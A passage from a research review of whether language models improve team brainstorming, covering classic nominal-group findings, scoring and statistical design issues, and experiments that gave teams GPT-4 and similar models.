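# Do language models improve team brainstorming? The evidence from controlled experiments

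## What was known about group brainstorming before language models

Brainstorming is a method for finding ideas in which people, usually in a group, name as many answers to a question as they can and judge them later. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularized the word with his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*, and psychologists began testing the method a few years later. Since 2023, researchers have added language models to the same kind of experiment. A language model is a system, such as ChatGPT, that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. The older experiments help readers interpret the newer ones because they established how well people do without a model. Their main result contradicts what most people believe about working in groups.

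### Osborn's rules and the first tests

Osborn gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, do not criticise, and combine or improve what others have suggested. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, trace these rules to two principles: people who do not fear criticism will share ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves, and a longer list is more likely to contain some good ones. In the 1957 edition of his book, Osborn also claimed that under these rules an ordinary person would come up with "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone.

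Four people in a room will nearly always produce more ideas than one person alone, so comparing the two doesn't show whether talking helped. In 1958 the psychologists Taylor, Berry and Block addressed this with what is now the standard baseline, the nominal group. They had people brainstorm alone for 12 minutes, then combined the lists of four people, counting each idea only once. The combined list is what one would expect from four people if conversation neither helped nor harmed them. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups of four, roughly the reverse of what Osborn had claimed.

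Later experiments mostly agreed. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 of them. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) reports that the result also held outside student samples, among 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Each person worked on some problems alone and others in a group of four, and the nominal groups again did better. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) pooled the research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found that interacting groups did worse in both the quantity and quality of ideas. The loss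 was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

In all six studies on Diehl and Stroebe's list that added up the quality scores of a group's ideas, the nominal groups scored higher, but such a total rises with the number of ideas even if the ideas are no better. Studies that used the average score or counted the good ideas showed no consistent pattern. Rietzschel and Nijstad read the later literature as showing that people who generate more ideas generate more good ones and more bad ones, while the average quality usually stays the same. A longer list is still useful because it offers more chances of one outstanding idea.

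### Why groups fall short

Psychologists had three explanations for the loss. The first was production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time and the others must wait. The second was evaluation apprehension, the fear of what others will think, which may persist even when members are told not to criticise. The third was reduced effort, known as social loafing or free riding. When a group pools its ideas, nobody can tell who contributed little, and each member may feel that the group would manage without them.

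Diehl and Stroebe, then at the University of Tübingen, ran four experiments to find out how much of the loss each explanation accounted for. The first tested whether people make less effort in groups. Forty-eight schoolboys aged 15 to 17 spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and the country's foreign "guest workers", half of them alone and half in groups of four. Some were told that their performance would be assessed individually, and others that only the pooled total counted. If loafing caused the loss, individual assessment should have closed most of the gap. It raised output from 24 ideas to 32 in real groups and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups. But the kind of assessment accounted for only 8% of the variance in the number of ideas, while working alone or together accounted for 83%.

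Across both kinds of assessment, the nominal groups in this experiment averaged 74.5 different ideas and the real groups 28. Diehl and Stroebe also had the ideas scored for originality and feasibility, and counted an idea as good if it got the top score on one scale and at least the second-best on the other. Nominal groups averaged 9.5 good ideas and real groups 2.5. The average originality and feasibility of the ideas did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

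Diehl and Stroebe next tested fear of judgement. In their second experiment, 36 psychology students brainstormed alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and others that psychology classes would later watch them on video. These students produced about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who expected no audience. Fear of judgement therefore reduced the number of ideas, but the experiment didn't test whether it explains the loss in groups. The third experiment, with 64 students, introduced the same threat to people working alone and to real groups. If group members already felt judged, an outside judge should reduce their output less. The results leaned that way but were far from statistically significant, and two groups per condition were too few to settle the question. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis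 with a larger experiment on 171 students in groups of three, is consistent with Diehl and Stroebe's doubts about this explanation. It found no significant harm from outside evaluation and significantly more ideas when blocking was low.

Nobody can take the waiting out of an ordinary conversation, so in their fourth experiment Diehl and Stroebe added waiting to solitary work. Sixty students, in sets of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. In some sets, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and a panel of lights that showed when one of the other three was speaking. In two conditions, the students could talk only when every light was off. In another, they saw the same lights but were allowed to ignore them.

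| Condition | Had to wait for others? | Could hear others? | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.7 |
| Ordinary solitary work | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait to speak cut students' output by more than half, even when they could not hear one another and so had no discussion to distract them and no listeners in the group to fear. Whether students had to wait accounted for 96% of the variance between the conditions. A shortage of speaking time does not explain the loss either, because talk filled only 73% of the session in ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory while they wait to speak, and develop no new ones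 in the meantime. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* presents a later cognitive theory of how this blocking disturbs thinking, and two studies that confirmed the theory's predictions.

Each condition had only three sets of four students, a very small sample by present standards, but the effect was large enough to show up. More than thirty years later, Rietzschel and Nijstad still ranked production blocking as the main cause, with low effort and fear of judgement contributing less.

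Osborn was partly right, because another person's idea can bring to mind knowledge that one would not have reached alone. Psychologists call this cognitive stimulation. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite evidence that groups whose members follow the rule of actively building on each other's suggestions do better than groups whose members ignore it. In a spoken session, though, people hear each other's ideas by taking turns to speak, so they also have to wait to share their own.

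### Writing and typing instead of talking

If groups lose ideas mainly because members have to wait to speak, it should help to let people write ideas down as they occur. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018) describes a way to do this called brainwriting. Members of a small group write ideas on slips of paper, which they either put in a shared pile or pass to a neighbour, who reads them and may add to them. Nobody waits for a turn, authorship is less conspicuous, and it is easy to notice when someone writes nothing. In one workshop that Paulus and colleagues ran, writing yielded twice as many ideas as talking. The paper also cites studies in which writing groups outperformed *nominal* groups, which is the comparison that tests Osborn's claim. It recommends that people work alone after the exchange to follow up on associations the group prompted.

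The evidence for brainwriting is thin, though its logic is attractive. Paulus and colleagues knew of no studies that compared different ways of sharing slips or examined how large a writing group should be. The Psychologist reported that Peter Heslin, who promoted the technique in a 2009 article, called for rigorous field research to "confirm or refute" his ideas about where it works.

Electronic brainstorming replaces the slips with networked computers. Everyone types at once, the software collects the ideas into a common list, often without names, and members read the list when they choose. A meta-analysis by DeRosa and colleagues found that electronic groups produced more non-redundant ideas and better ideas than face-to-face groups, but members of the electronic groups were less satisfied with the process.

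In 1999, researchers disagreed sharply over whether electronic groups also outperform people working apart. Pinsonneault and colleagues, in *Electronic Brainstorming*, called the evidence for that advantage weak. Dennis and Valacich replied in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* that the benefit was an illusion for small groups but clear for large ones. In their rejoinder, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, Pinsonneault and colleagues took "large" to mean nine or more members and argued that neither theory nor data established an advantage even for groups of that size. Neither side claimed that a team of four would do better with a shared electronic list than with four separate ones.

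Researchers have also studied why people continue to believe in group brainstorming. In 1994 Stroebe and Diehl attributed the belief to an "illusion of group effectivity". One explanation, which The Psychologist summarised from work by Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, is that a group session feels continuously active, so members sense progress even while contributing nothing. People may also remember others' ideas as their own. Participants' reports that they enjoyed a session or felt productive in it, with or without a computer, may therefore be a poor guide to how productive it was. Group sessions can still be worth holding for other reasons, such as team spirit and the chance to learn what colleagues know.

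Groups must also choose which ideas to pursue, and an advantage in generating ideas can be lost at that stage. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) found that nominal groups generated more ideas than interacting groups, and more original ones, and examined whether this helped them select better ideas. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad's review, the ideas that groups selected were in several studies no better than the average of all the ideas they had generated, partly because groups prefer ideas that look feasible to ones that are original. Studies of individuals have found similar results.

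### What a language model could change

A language model can produce a page of ideas within seconds. Team members who each have access to a model need not wait for anyone, which could remove production blocking, though a team that shares one screen may wait while somebody types and again while everybody reads. A private request also has no human audience. In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a study of classroom debate teams, participants reported less social anxiety when they could put questions to a model, but the task was not brainstorming, and their reports do not show that they had more ideas. A model might also do harm by reducing effort. Harkins and Petty showed in 1982 that people produced fewer ideas when they believed that everyone in their group was working on the same object, presumably because their own contribution seemed dispensable. A model that lists twenty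 ideas on request could strengthen that feeling.

How a team arranges its work may matter as much as whether it has a model. Diehl and Stroebe advised in 1987 that people develop ideas alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes much the same sequence with a model added. Each member uses the model privately, the ideas go into an anonymous pool where the model groups near-duplicates, and the team begins discussion only after that. This proposal draws on the older research and would need to be shown to outperform the baseline from that research.

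That baseline is harder to beat than an ordinary meeting. Stroebe and Diehl concluded in their 1994 review that even the most successful remedies for blocking had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached by working alone. If a tool had doubled the output of the real groups of schoolboys in Tübingen from 28 ideas to 56, they would still have produced fewer than the 74.5 ideas from four boys working in separate rooms without it. An experiment in which a team with a model outperforms a team that only talks sets a low standard, because people working separately and pooling their ideas would probably outperform that team too. The more demanding comparison is with the same number of people working apart, and the fairest version gives each of them a model as well.

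## How the experiments are designed and scored

A team with a model can be compared with the same number of people working separately, each with a model, but most experiments since 2023 have made simpler comparisons. They also differ in what they count as a good result, so two can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

### The main comparisons

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
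|---|---|---|
| Team with a model against team without | Whether a team that meets anyway should use a model | Whether the members needed to meet |
| One person with a model against a team | Whether a model can stand in for colleagues | Whether the team would gain from a model too |
| One person with a model against one person alone | Whether a model helps an individual | How a model affects people who work together |
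| Human partner against model partner | Which partner is more useful | Whether either is better than no partner |
| Model alone against people | Whose ideas score higher | How well people would do with the model |

One experiment can cover several rows. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Researchers can use these four conditions to check whether a model adds as much to a pair as to an individual. There was no nominal group, so a pair may outperform an individual simply because it has two people.

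Comparisons between one person and a team also have to account for working time. Four people who meet for 30 minutes spend two hours between them, while one person with a model spends half an hour. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) point out in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that the older brainstorming experiments equalised the total. A manager may not want that correction, because if one employee with a model matches a team, the hours saved are the benefit. But that result won't explain why the two performed equally, since colleagues bring different knowledge as well as extra time, and they also get in each other's way.

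When an experiment compares one person working with a model to one person working alone, researchers must decide whose ideas to count. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) gave 75 participants ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste and let some of them request ideas from GPT-3.5. The researchers scored the sessions twice, once on the ideas participants thought of themselves and once on the joint list. The joint score favors participants who had the model, since they could copy a suggestion with one click, so only the score for their own ideas shows whether the model made them more or less inventive. Even the joint score can't establish that the person and the model complement each other, because the pair would have to outperform both the person alone and the model alone, and the experiment had no model-only condition.

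Replacing a human partner with a model keeps the number of contributors constant, so it is a cleaner test of what a colleague provides. But people also no longer have to wait for their partner, and they may behave differently when they know their partner is a machine.

Comparisons between people and a model working alone depend heavily on which people supply the ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 product ideas from GPT-4 with 200 drawn at random from those 50 students produced for a course in 2021. At that date, it is very unlikely that a chatbot wrote any of the students' ideas. The students worked independently, so their pooled ideas resemble those of a large nominal group, and the result does not show how the model compares with a team whose members talk to each other.

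### Why the team is the unit

Suppose researchers give a model to half of 50 four-person teams, chosen at random, and then ask all 200 members how satisfied they were. They have 200 answers but made only 50 random assignments. Because team members share one conversation, a domineering colleague or a good early idea affects the whole team. Their answers will resemble one another, so a second answer from the same team adds less information than an answer from another team would.

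The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. NIH's *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, defines it as the average correlation on the outcome between members of the same group. Imagine that each person's answer has a variance of 1. If four answers are unrelated, their average has a variance of 1/4. If every pair of answers correlates at the level of the ICC, the variance of the average grows to 1/4 × (1 + 3 × ICC). For a team of any size *m*, the factor by which it grows is the design effect:

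design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With teams of four and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 200 answers carry as much information as 125 answers from unconnected people. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes the simplest way to plan for this: calculate the sample size for separate individuals and multiply it by the design effect. A study that would need 100 separate people needs 160 in teams of four. The paper also notes that the formula's assumptions do not always hold.

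The ICC of 0.2 is only an illustration. According to NIH, the ICC in public health trials is usually between 0.01 and 0.05, but it is often large in small groups such as married couples. A brainstorming team is small and its members talk throughout, so 0.2 doesn't seem too high. If all four members of a team always gave the same answer, the ICC would be 1 and the design effect 4, so each team would count as one person.

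NIH warns that researchers who ignore the resemblance between members of the same team will report too many false positives, often far too many. The warning also applies when only one side of the experiment has teams, such as when one person using a model is compared with a team. Adding more teams usually increases a study's statistical power more than making each team larger.

The design effect matters for outcomes that each member supplies, such as answers to a questionnaire. A team that hands in one joint solution has one score, however many members it has, which is why the 791 people at Procter & Gamble supplied 550 solutions for analysis.

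Counting ideas or ratings also makes the sample look larger than it is. Girotra and colleagues analysed 8,950 ratings of business value, but these came from 22 group sessions. Their statistical model correctly allowed for differences between groups and between raters. Even when a brainstorming study reports thousands of observations, readers should check the number of teams.

### Scoring single ideas

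Quality means the overall merit of an idea, and studies differ in who judges it. The Procter & Gamble study used experts in business and technology, who scored each solution from 1 to 10. Girotra and colleagues used larger, less experienced panels. Forty-one business students rated the commercial value of each idea, and 88 students from the target market rated how likely they were to buy the product. In both studies the raters did not know which condition an idea came from. Without this blind rating, a judge's opinion of AI could affect the scores.

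Purchase intent, or likelihood of buying, has the advantage of coming from possible customers. Terwiesch and colleagues collected about 20 answers per idea on a five-step scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and converted the steps into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A product scores 0.625 if half the raters might or might not buy it and half probably would. But the raters don't pay anything, and a customer who likes a product's description may not know whether a company could make it at the price.

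Feasibility is how practical an idea is to carry out, and experts can usually judge it better than customers can. Some studies instead rate usefulness, which is broader because an idea that would be useful if it worked may still be impossible to carry out. The food-waste experiment asked judges only how useful an idea was.

Novelty is how new or unusual a single idea seems, so ratings depend on what the rater already knows. A specialist might recognise an old design that a student has never seen. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how novel each product was "relative to other products you have seen".

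Raters may not be able to judge these qualities separately. Girotra and colleagues asked two graduate students to score each idea's feasibility, novelty, demand, overall value and specificity. The five scores were so closely correlated that the researchers stopped distinguishing between them and used the larger panels. Terwiesch and colleagues had separate panels rate novelty and purchase intent, and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.08). This difference may be because a person who scores everything in one sitting lets a general impression influence each score. If so, separate scores from the same expert are weaker evidence than they seem.

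Researchers also have to decide whether to rate every idea or only those that participants select. Ratings of selected ideas reflect skill at choosing ideas as well as skill at having them. In the food-waste experiment, participants picked their four best ideas for the judges. The researchers also used GPT-4 to score the full list and counted the ideas that scored above a threshold.

Ratings are often fairly reliable when averaged across a panel but unreliable when they come from a single judge. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, the average ratings of five blind judges had a reliability of 0.86 for novelty and 0.74 for value, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of one judge from that of a panel, gives about 0.56 for novelty and 0.36 for value. The judges apparently found unusual ideas easier to recognise than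 useful ones, and a study with only one or two raters per idea would have had a very noisy measure of value.

Bigger panels do not remove the noise entirely. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite the students' ideas in a different style, then showed the two versions of each idea to different people. The average purchase intent for the original ideas had a correlation of 0.53 with the average for their rewritten versions. The new wording may explain some of the mismatch, but the overall average score hardly changed, so much of the mismatch is probably disagreement about the products.

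### Measuring how different the ideas are

Researchers measure diversity across a whole set of ideas, because ten people can each propose something that seems novel to a judge and still all propose much the same thing. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare the lists to measure how much the ideas differ.

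Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate the principle with three products for students. BookBuddy is an adjustable book holder, the second product is an adjustable laptop riser, and the Hydration Harness is a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. Their software gave each idea 512 numbers, none of which has a meaning that a person could read off. For a calculation by hand, imagine that it gave only three, and that these did have meanings:

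| Idea | Comfort at a desk | Holding an object | Drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookBuddy | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Laptop riser | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Hydration Harness | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The cosine similarity of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for every row here. BookBuddy and the laptop riser score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) / 25 = 0.96, so they are nearly the same idea. BookBuddy and the harness score 9/25 = 0.36, and the riser and the harness score 12/25 = 0.48. The average of the three pairs is 0.60. Some studies subtract the average from 1, which gives a diversity of 0.40 here, so that a higher number means more variety.

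The typical average similarity between ideas varies by task. In the five sets of human ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues examined, it ranged from 0.11, for a task about the consequences of imaginary events, to 0.38, for proposals on reusing materials. An average of 0.3 would therefore mean that the ideas were unusually similar for the first task but unusually varied for the second. Averages are comparable only between pools of ideas that answer the same question and are measured with the same software.

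Wording can affect the result as well as content, since a model tends to write every idea in one style. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore rephrased all the ideas, both human and AI-generated, and measured them again. Most of the difference between the pools remained. They also tried other measures, including one that compares each idea with the average position of the rest and one that takes the average link length in the shortest possible network connecting all the ideas.

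In an older method that needs no embeddings, a coder sorts the ideas from a session into categories and counts the categories. Psychologists call this count flexibility. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on how narrow the categories are.

### Speed and satisfaction

Researchers can measure speed as the time a team takes to finish a set task. When every session has the same length, they count ideas instead, a measure called fluency. They then cannot tell whether a model saves time. An experiment that fixes the number of ideas cannot show whether a model increases it. At Procter & Gamble, for example, everyone began with exactly five ideas.

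Fluency, the number of ideas produced, is also less informative when a model can generate hundreds of them. The food-waste experiment limited this problem by having the model give three suggestions per request and counting only those the participant copied to the list. The total therefore reflects the participant's choices, though accepting an idea takes much less work than coming up with one.

Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires, which provide evidence about participants' experience, not their output. *The Cybernetic Teammate* measured the change in enthusiasm, energy and excitement between the start and end of the task, and separately the change in anxiety, frustration and distress. A pair's score was the average of its two members' scores. The food-waste study used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of questions about how demanding a task felt.

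### What determines the best idea

Most of these measures describe the typical idea, but a company that wants a new product needs only one outstanding idea. Girotra and colleagues argued that brainstorming research had neglected this. In their model, the quality of a group's final idea depends on how many ideas the group has, how good they are on average, how widely their quality varies, and how well the group can tell which is best.

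The mathematics treats the quality of each idea as a random draw. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that an idea has a quality of *z* or less. If the draws are independent, the probability that all *n* ideas have a quality of *z* or less is *F*(*z*)ⁿ. This probability can only fall as *n* grows, so the expected quality of the best idea can only rise. A higher average quality also raises the expected quality of the best idea. A wider spread generally does too, because bad ideas can be discarded.

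Girotra and colleagues tested the model on 44 students who had training in idea generation. In groups of four, the students came up with ideas for new sports products or products for student rooms. Every student worked under two arrangements. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20, which is close to what Diehl and Stroebe had advised in 1987.

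Groups that began with solitary work produced about 28 ideas, compared with about 12 for groups that worked together throughout. Their ideas scored an average of 4.93 out of 10 for purchase intent, against 4.58. The gap was much wider among each group's five best ideas, at 6.20 against 5.30, and ratings of business value showed the same pattern. The spread of quality did not differ reliably. The gap among the best ideas may be inflated, because the same ratings were presumably used both to pick those ideas and to score them. Some ideas rank highly because they happened to get generous raters, and this is more likely to happen in a longer list.

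Both kinds of group were poor at recognising their best ideas. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the panel's was below 0.2 in every case. When members started alone, the five ideas their group selected averaged 4.95 for purchase intent, barely above the 4.93 average for all their ideas.

The experiment also bears on Osborn's advice to build on other people's suggestions. Coders sorted each idea by features such as the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many it shared with the idea just before it. Groups that stayed together built on previous ideas more, but this did not improve the ideas, and by one measure it made them slightly worse. This conflicts with the evidence Rietzschel and Nijstad cite for building. The count is crude, however, because it misses an idea that improves on something said ten minutes earlier.

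To compare the four factors, suppose that idea quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is measured in standard deviations. A difference between two conditions in this unit is called an effect size. *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a standard table, gives the best of 5 ideas as 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, the best of 10 as 1.54, and the best of 20 as 1.87. Going from 5 ideas to 10 therefore raises the expected best by about 0.38 standard deviations.

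At Procter & Gamble, individuals with the model produced solutions 0.37 standard deviations better than individuals without it. The figure is for finished solutions, not first ideas, but it gives a realistic size for a gain. If a model raised each of 5 ideas by 0.37 standard deviations, the best would on average be 1.53 standard deviations above the mean for unaided ideas, about the same gain as doubling the list to 10 without the model.

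If the ideas vary less in quality, that could cancel the gain. With 5 ideas, the benefit of 0.37 disappears if the spread shrinks by 32%. With 20 ideas, a 20% reduction is enough, because a longer list depends more on its extremes. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since ten versions of one product are not ten separate ideas.

The outcome also depends on how well a group chooses among its ideas. If the group's judgements correlate with true quality at 0.2, the idea it picks will on average be only a fifth as far above the list's mean quality as the best idea is.

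| List of ideas | Best idea on the list | Idea chosen with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ideas | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| 10 ideas | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 20 ideas | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 5 ideas, each better by 0.37 | 1.53 | 0.60 |

For a group that chooses this badly, doubling the list from 5 to 10 ideas adds only 0.08, while raising the quality of every idea still adds the full 0.37. A model that only supplies more ideas would help such a group little unless someone else chose among them.

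The same arithmetic applies to pairs that submit one joint solution. The better of two independent solutions is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If someone can reliably pick the better solution, a pair has to beat the average individual by that much to match two people working separately. If the person picking judges only as well as the students did, the pair has to beat the average individual by only about 0.11 standard deviations.

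## Laboratory experiments that gave teams a language model

In February 2023, 16 students in a university design course took part in an early study of team brainstorming with a language model (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*). Working in five teams, they wrote ideas separately on a shared online board and then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, for more. The students wrote 97 ideas themselves, took 29 from the model and developed another 22 with its help. On average, they rated the jointly developed ideas 4.81 out of 5 for innovation, compared with 4.31 for their own ideas and 4.25 for the model's. Four of the five teams chose a semester project that combined human ideas with the model's, and the fifth built on one of the model's ideas.

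But every team had the model, so the study can't show what the students would have come up with in the same time without it. The joint ideas also came after the teams had read everything else on the board, and the students gave these scores themselves. A controlled test needs some teams randomly assigned to work without a model.

### A randomised test with articles and a business strategy

In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) of Tsinghua University ran such a test with a much stronger model. They recruited 435 working professionals and college students and formed 122 teams of three to five. They randomly assigned each team no model, one shared ChatGPT account running GPT-4, or one account per member. Each team wrote a series of articles for college students on job hunting and careers, and a strategy for taking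 a traditional retail chain digital. Six raters who did not know which condition each team was in scored each piece of work from 1 to 10.

| Condition | Teams | Quality | Novelty | Usefulness | Standard deviation of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 42 | 5.59 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 1.14 |
| One shared account | 41 | 5.99 | 5.77 | 5.86 | 0.78 |
| One account per member | 39 | 5.97 | 5.80 | 5.92 | 0.91 |

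Access to a model raised quality by 0.42 points, novelty by 0.34 and usefulness by 0.25, after adjustment for team differences such as age, education and size. The gain in usefulness was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Access explained 3.7% of the variance in quality, 2.5% in novelty and 1.4% in usefulness. Li and colleagues contrast this with studies of individuals in which a model explained 20% to 60% of the variance. But a gain can be worthwhile even if it explains a small share of variance. The 0.42-point increase in quality is about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.37 that individuals gained at Procter & Gamble.

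The evidence is a little weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Each team produced two pieces of work, but the analysis appears to treat all 244 pieces as independent. If a team's two scores had a 0.3 correlation, the design effect would be 1.3 and the margins of error would be about 14% wider. With that correction, the gain in quality would still be statistically significant, and the gain in novelty would be borderline.

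Most of the gain came from the second of the two tasks, where quality rose by about 0.6 points. On the first, apparently the careers articles, quality rose by less than 0.2 points with either form of access, and usefulness hardly changed. A strategy probably depends more on ideas than careers articles do, but two tasks are too few to establish that this explains the difference.

Neither task is brainstorming in Osborn's sense. The teams handed in finished documents, so the scores reflect research, organisation and prose as well as ideas, and GPT-4's fluent writing may have raised them. Raters judged even novelty from the whole document. Li and colleagues did not count the ideas or measure how much they differed, and they did not compare the teams with people who worked apart and pooled their results. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 helped teams with professional writing and planning,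 but indirect evidence about brainstorming. The paper was posted in May 2024, and no later journal version with different results seems to have appeared.

### One shared account or one per member

Li and colleagues found almost no difference between teams that shared one account and teams whose four members each had their own, even though separate accounts meant nobody had to wait for a turn at the keyboard. Teams with separate accounts scored 0.02 points lower on quality, 0.05 higher on novelty and 0.09 higher on usefulness, and none of these differences was significant. Their Bayesian analysis favours "no difference" by more than 1,000 to 1, but such a ratio depends heavily on what the analyst assumes beforehand about the likely size of an effect, and Li and colleagues used default assumptions. The ordinary margin of error is less decisive. For quality, it runs from a loss of 0.29 points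 to a gain of 0.25, which would be more than half of what teams gained from having a model at all.

Teams whose members each had an account had more extreme results, both good and bad, than teams with a shared account. Larger teams, and teams whose members knew each other or scored higher on an IQ test, seemed to benefit more from the extra accounts, though most of these results were only marginally significant. Teams without a model varied most, as the last column of the table shows. This variation matters to a company that gives several teams the same problem and uses only the best answer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten pieces of work would average about 7.3 without a model, 7.2 with a shared account and 7.4 with individual accounts. On this rough calculation, the company would gain almost nothing from the model, even though its typical team would do better.

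In the teams where everyone had an account, Li and colleagues also used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly members shared the typing. The coefficient is 0 if everyone types the same amount and approaches 1 if one person does it all. Teams in which one or two people wrote most of the text sent to the model scored higher on quality, novelty and usefulness. The number of exchanges with the model showed no such pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that a team may do well to have an "AI specialist", but they did not assign anyone to that role. Teams that sent the model more text in total also scored higher, so the link between uneven typing and higher scores may arise because some teams happened to have one keen or skilled member.

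In a smaller experiment that did assign access unequally, *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (Han and Ren, 2025), 60 two-person teams were divided between no access to a model, access for one member and access for both. The pairs in which only one person had access produced the best work and finished fastest. Han and Ren link the speed to a more concentrated and uneven pattern of asking questions within the pair. They link the quality to friction, because these pairs had more negative exchanges and their members' views of the task differed more. These explanations rest on correlations, since the experiment randomised access but not how the pairs worked together. Each of the three conditions also had only about 20 pairs. The comparison differs somewhat from the one Li and colleagues made, because a whole team can use a shared account, whereas here one partner had to rely on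 the other.

### Speed, satisfaction and people working alone

Teams with a model did not finish significantly faster in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the estimate suggested that they were slightly slower. Teams with an account for each member may have taken a little longer than those with a shared account, though this difference was only marginally significant. A model can draft a strategy in a minute, but the members still have to read it and agree on what to keep.

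Members of teams with a model reported more confidence in their team and more satisfaction, though the difference in satisfaction was significant only at the looser 10% level. They did not report better coordination or a fuller exchange of information. Participants knew whether they had ChatGPT, and the older research found that people can feel productive in groups that are not, so these answers are weak evidence about the work itself.

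In a second experiment, 139 people did the same two tasks alone with GPT-4. They finished significantly faster than the teams, but this may have been because they had no colleagues to consult. Nobody in either experiment worked alone without a model, so the difference does not show that the model saves time.

Their work averaged 5.22 for quality, below even the teams without a model. When Li and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the gap between these individuals and the teams without a model shrank from 0.38 points to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. This result is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that a model reduces the need for traditional teams. The adjustment doesn't show that the individuals would have caught up if told to work longer, because those who chose to spend more time may also have been more careful or more interested.

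A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues recruited the 139 individuals separately, rather than randomly assigning people to work alone or in a team. The individuals were about two years younger on average than the team members. A separate panel rated the individuals' work, and it may have been stricter or more lenient than the panel that rated the teams. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Statistical controls for age, education and IQ help, but they can't correct for differences between the panels. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, is better evidence on whether one person with a model can match a team.

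### Teams that generated ideas

Two later experiments used tasks closer to brainstorming. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono studied 24 participants in groups of three. The groups typed ideas into a Slack channel for 15 minutes under Osborn's four rules, on topics such as how a café could increase its sales. In one condition, they could also ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for ideas, and it posted three in the channel each time.

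With the model available, the number of ideas people contributed themselves fell from 17.4 per group to 8.1. People supplied about 40% of all the ideas in that round, so the total including the model's was probably around 20, slightly more than the groups had produced without it. Kamada and colleagues scored only the human ideas, using two raters and a computer analysis of meaning. They found no significant difference on any of seven measures, which included originality, feasibility and variety. But with eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

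Participants also rated their own effort lower with the model (5.03 out of 7) than without it (5.67), although the difference was not quite significant. The model may have encouraged loafing, but it is also possible that people contributed less because they spent part of the 15 minutes writing requests and reading replies, and had no reason to type an idea that the model had already posted. Fatigue may also account for some of the drop, because every group worked without the model first.

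In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. Each team had to combine two everyday things, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into one or more new products. They had 15 minutes to collect ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to check the result. Members communicated only by typed chat. In the conditions with a model, each member could also question DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, in a private panel. Four raters with industry experience scored every proposal without knowing which condition it came from, and originality made up 70% of the score.

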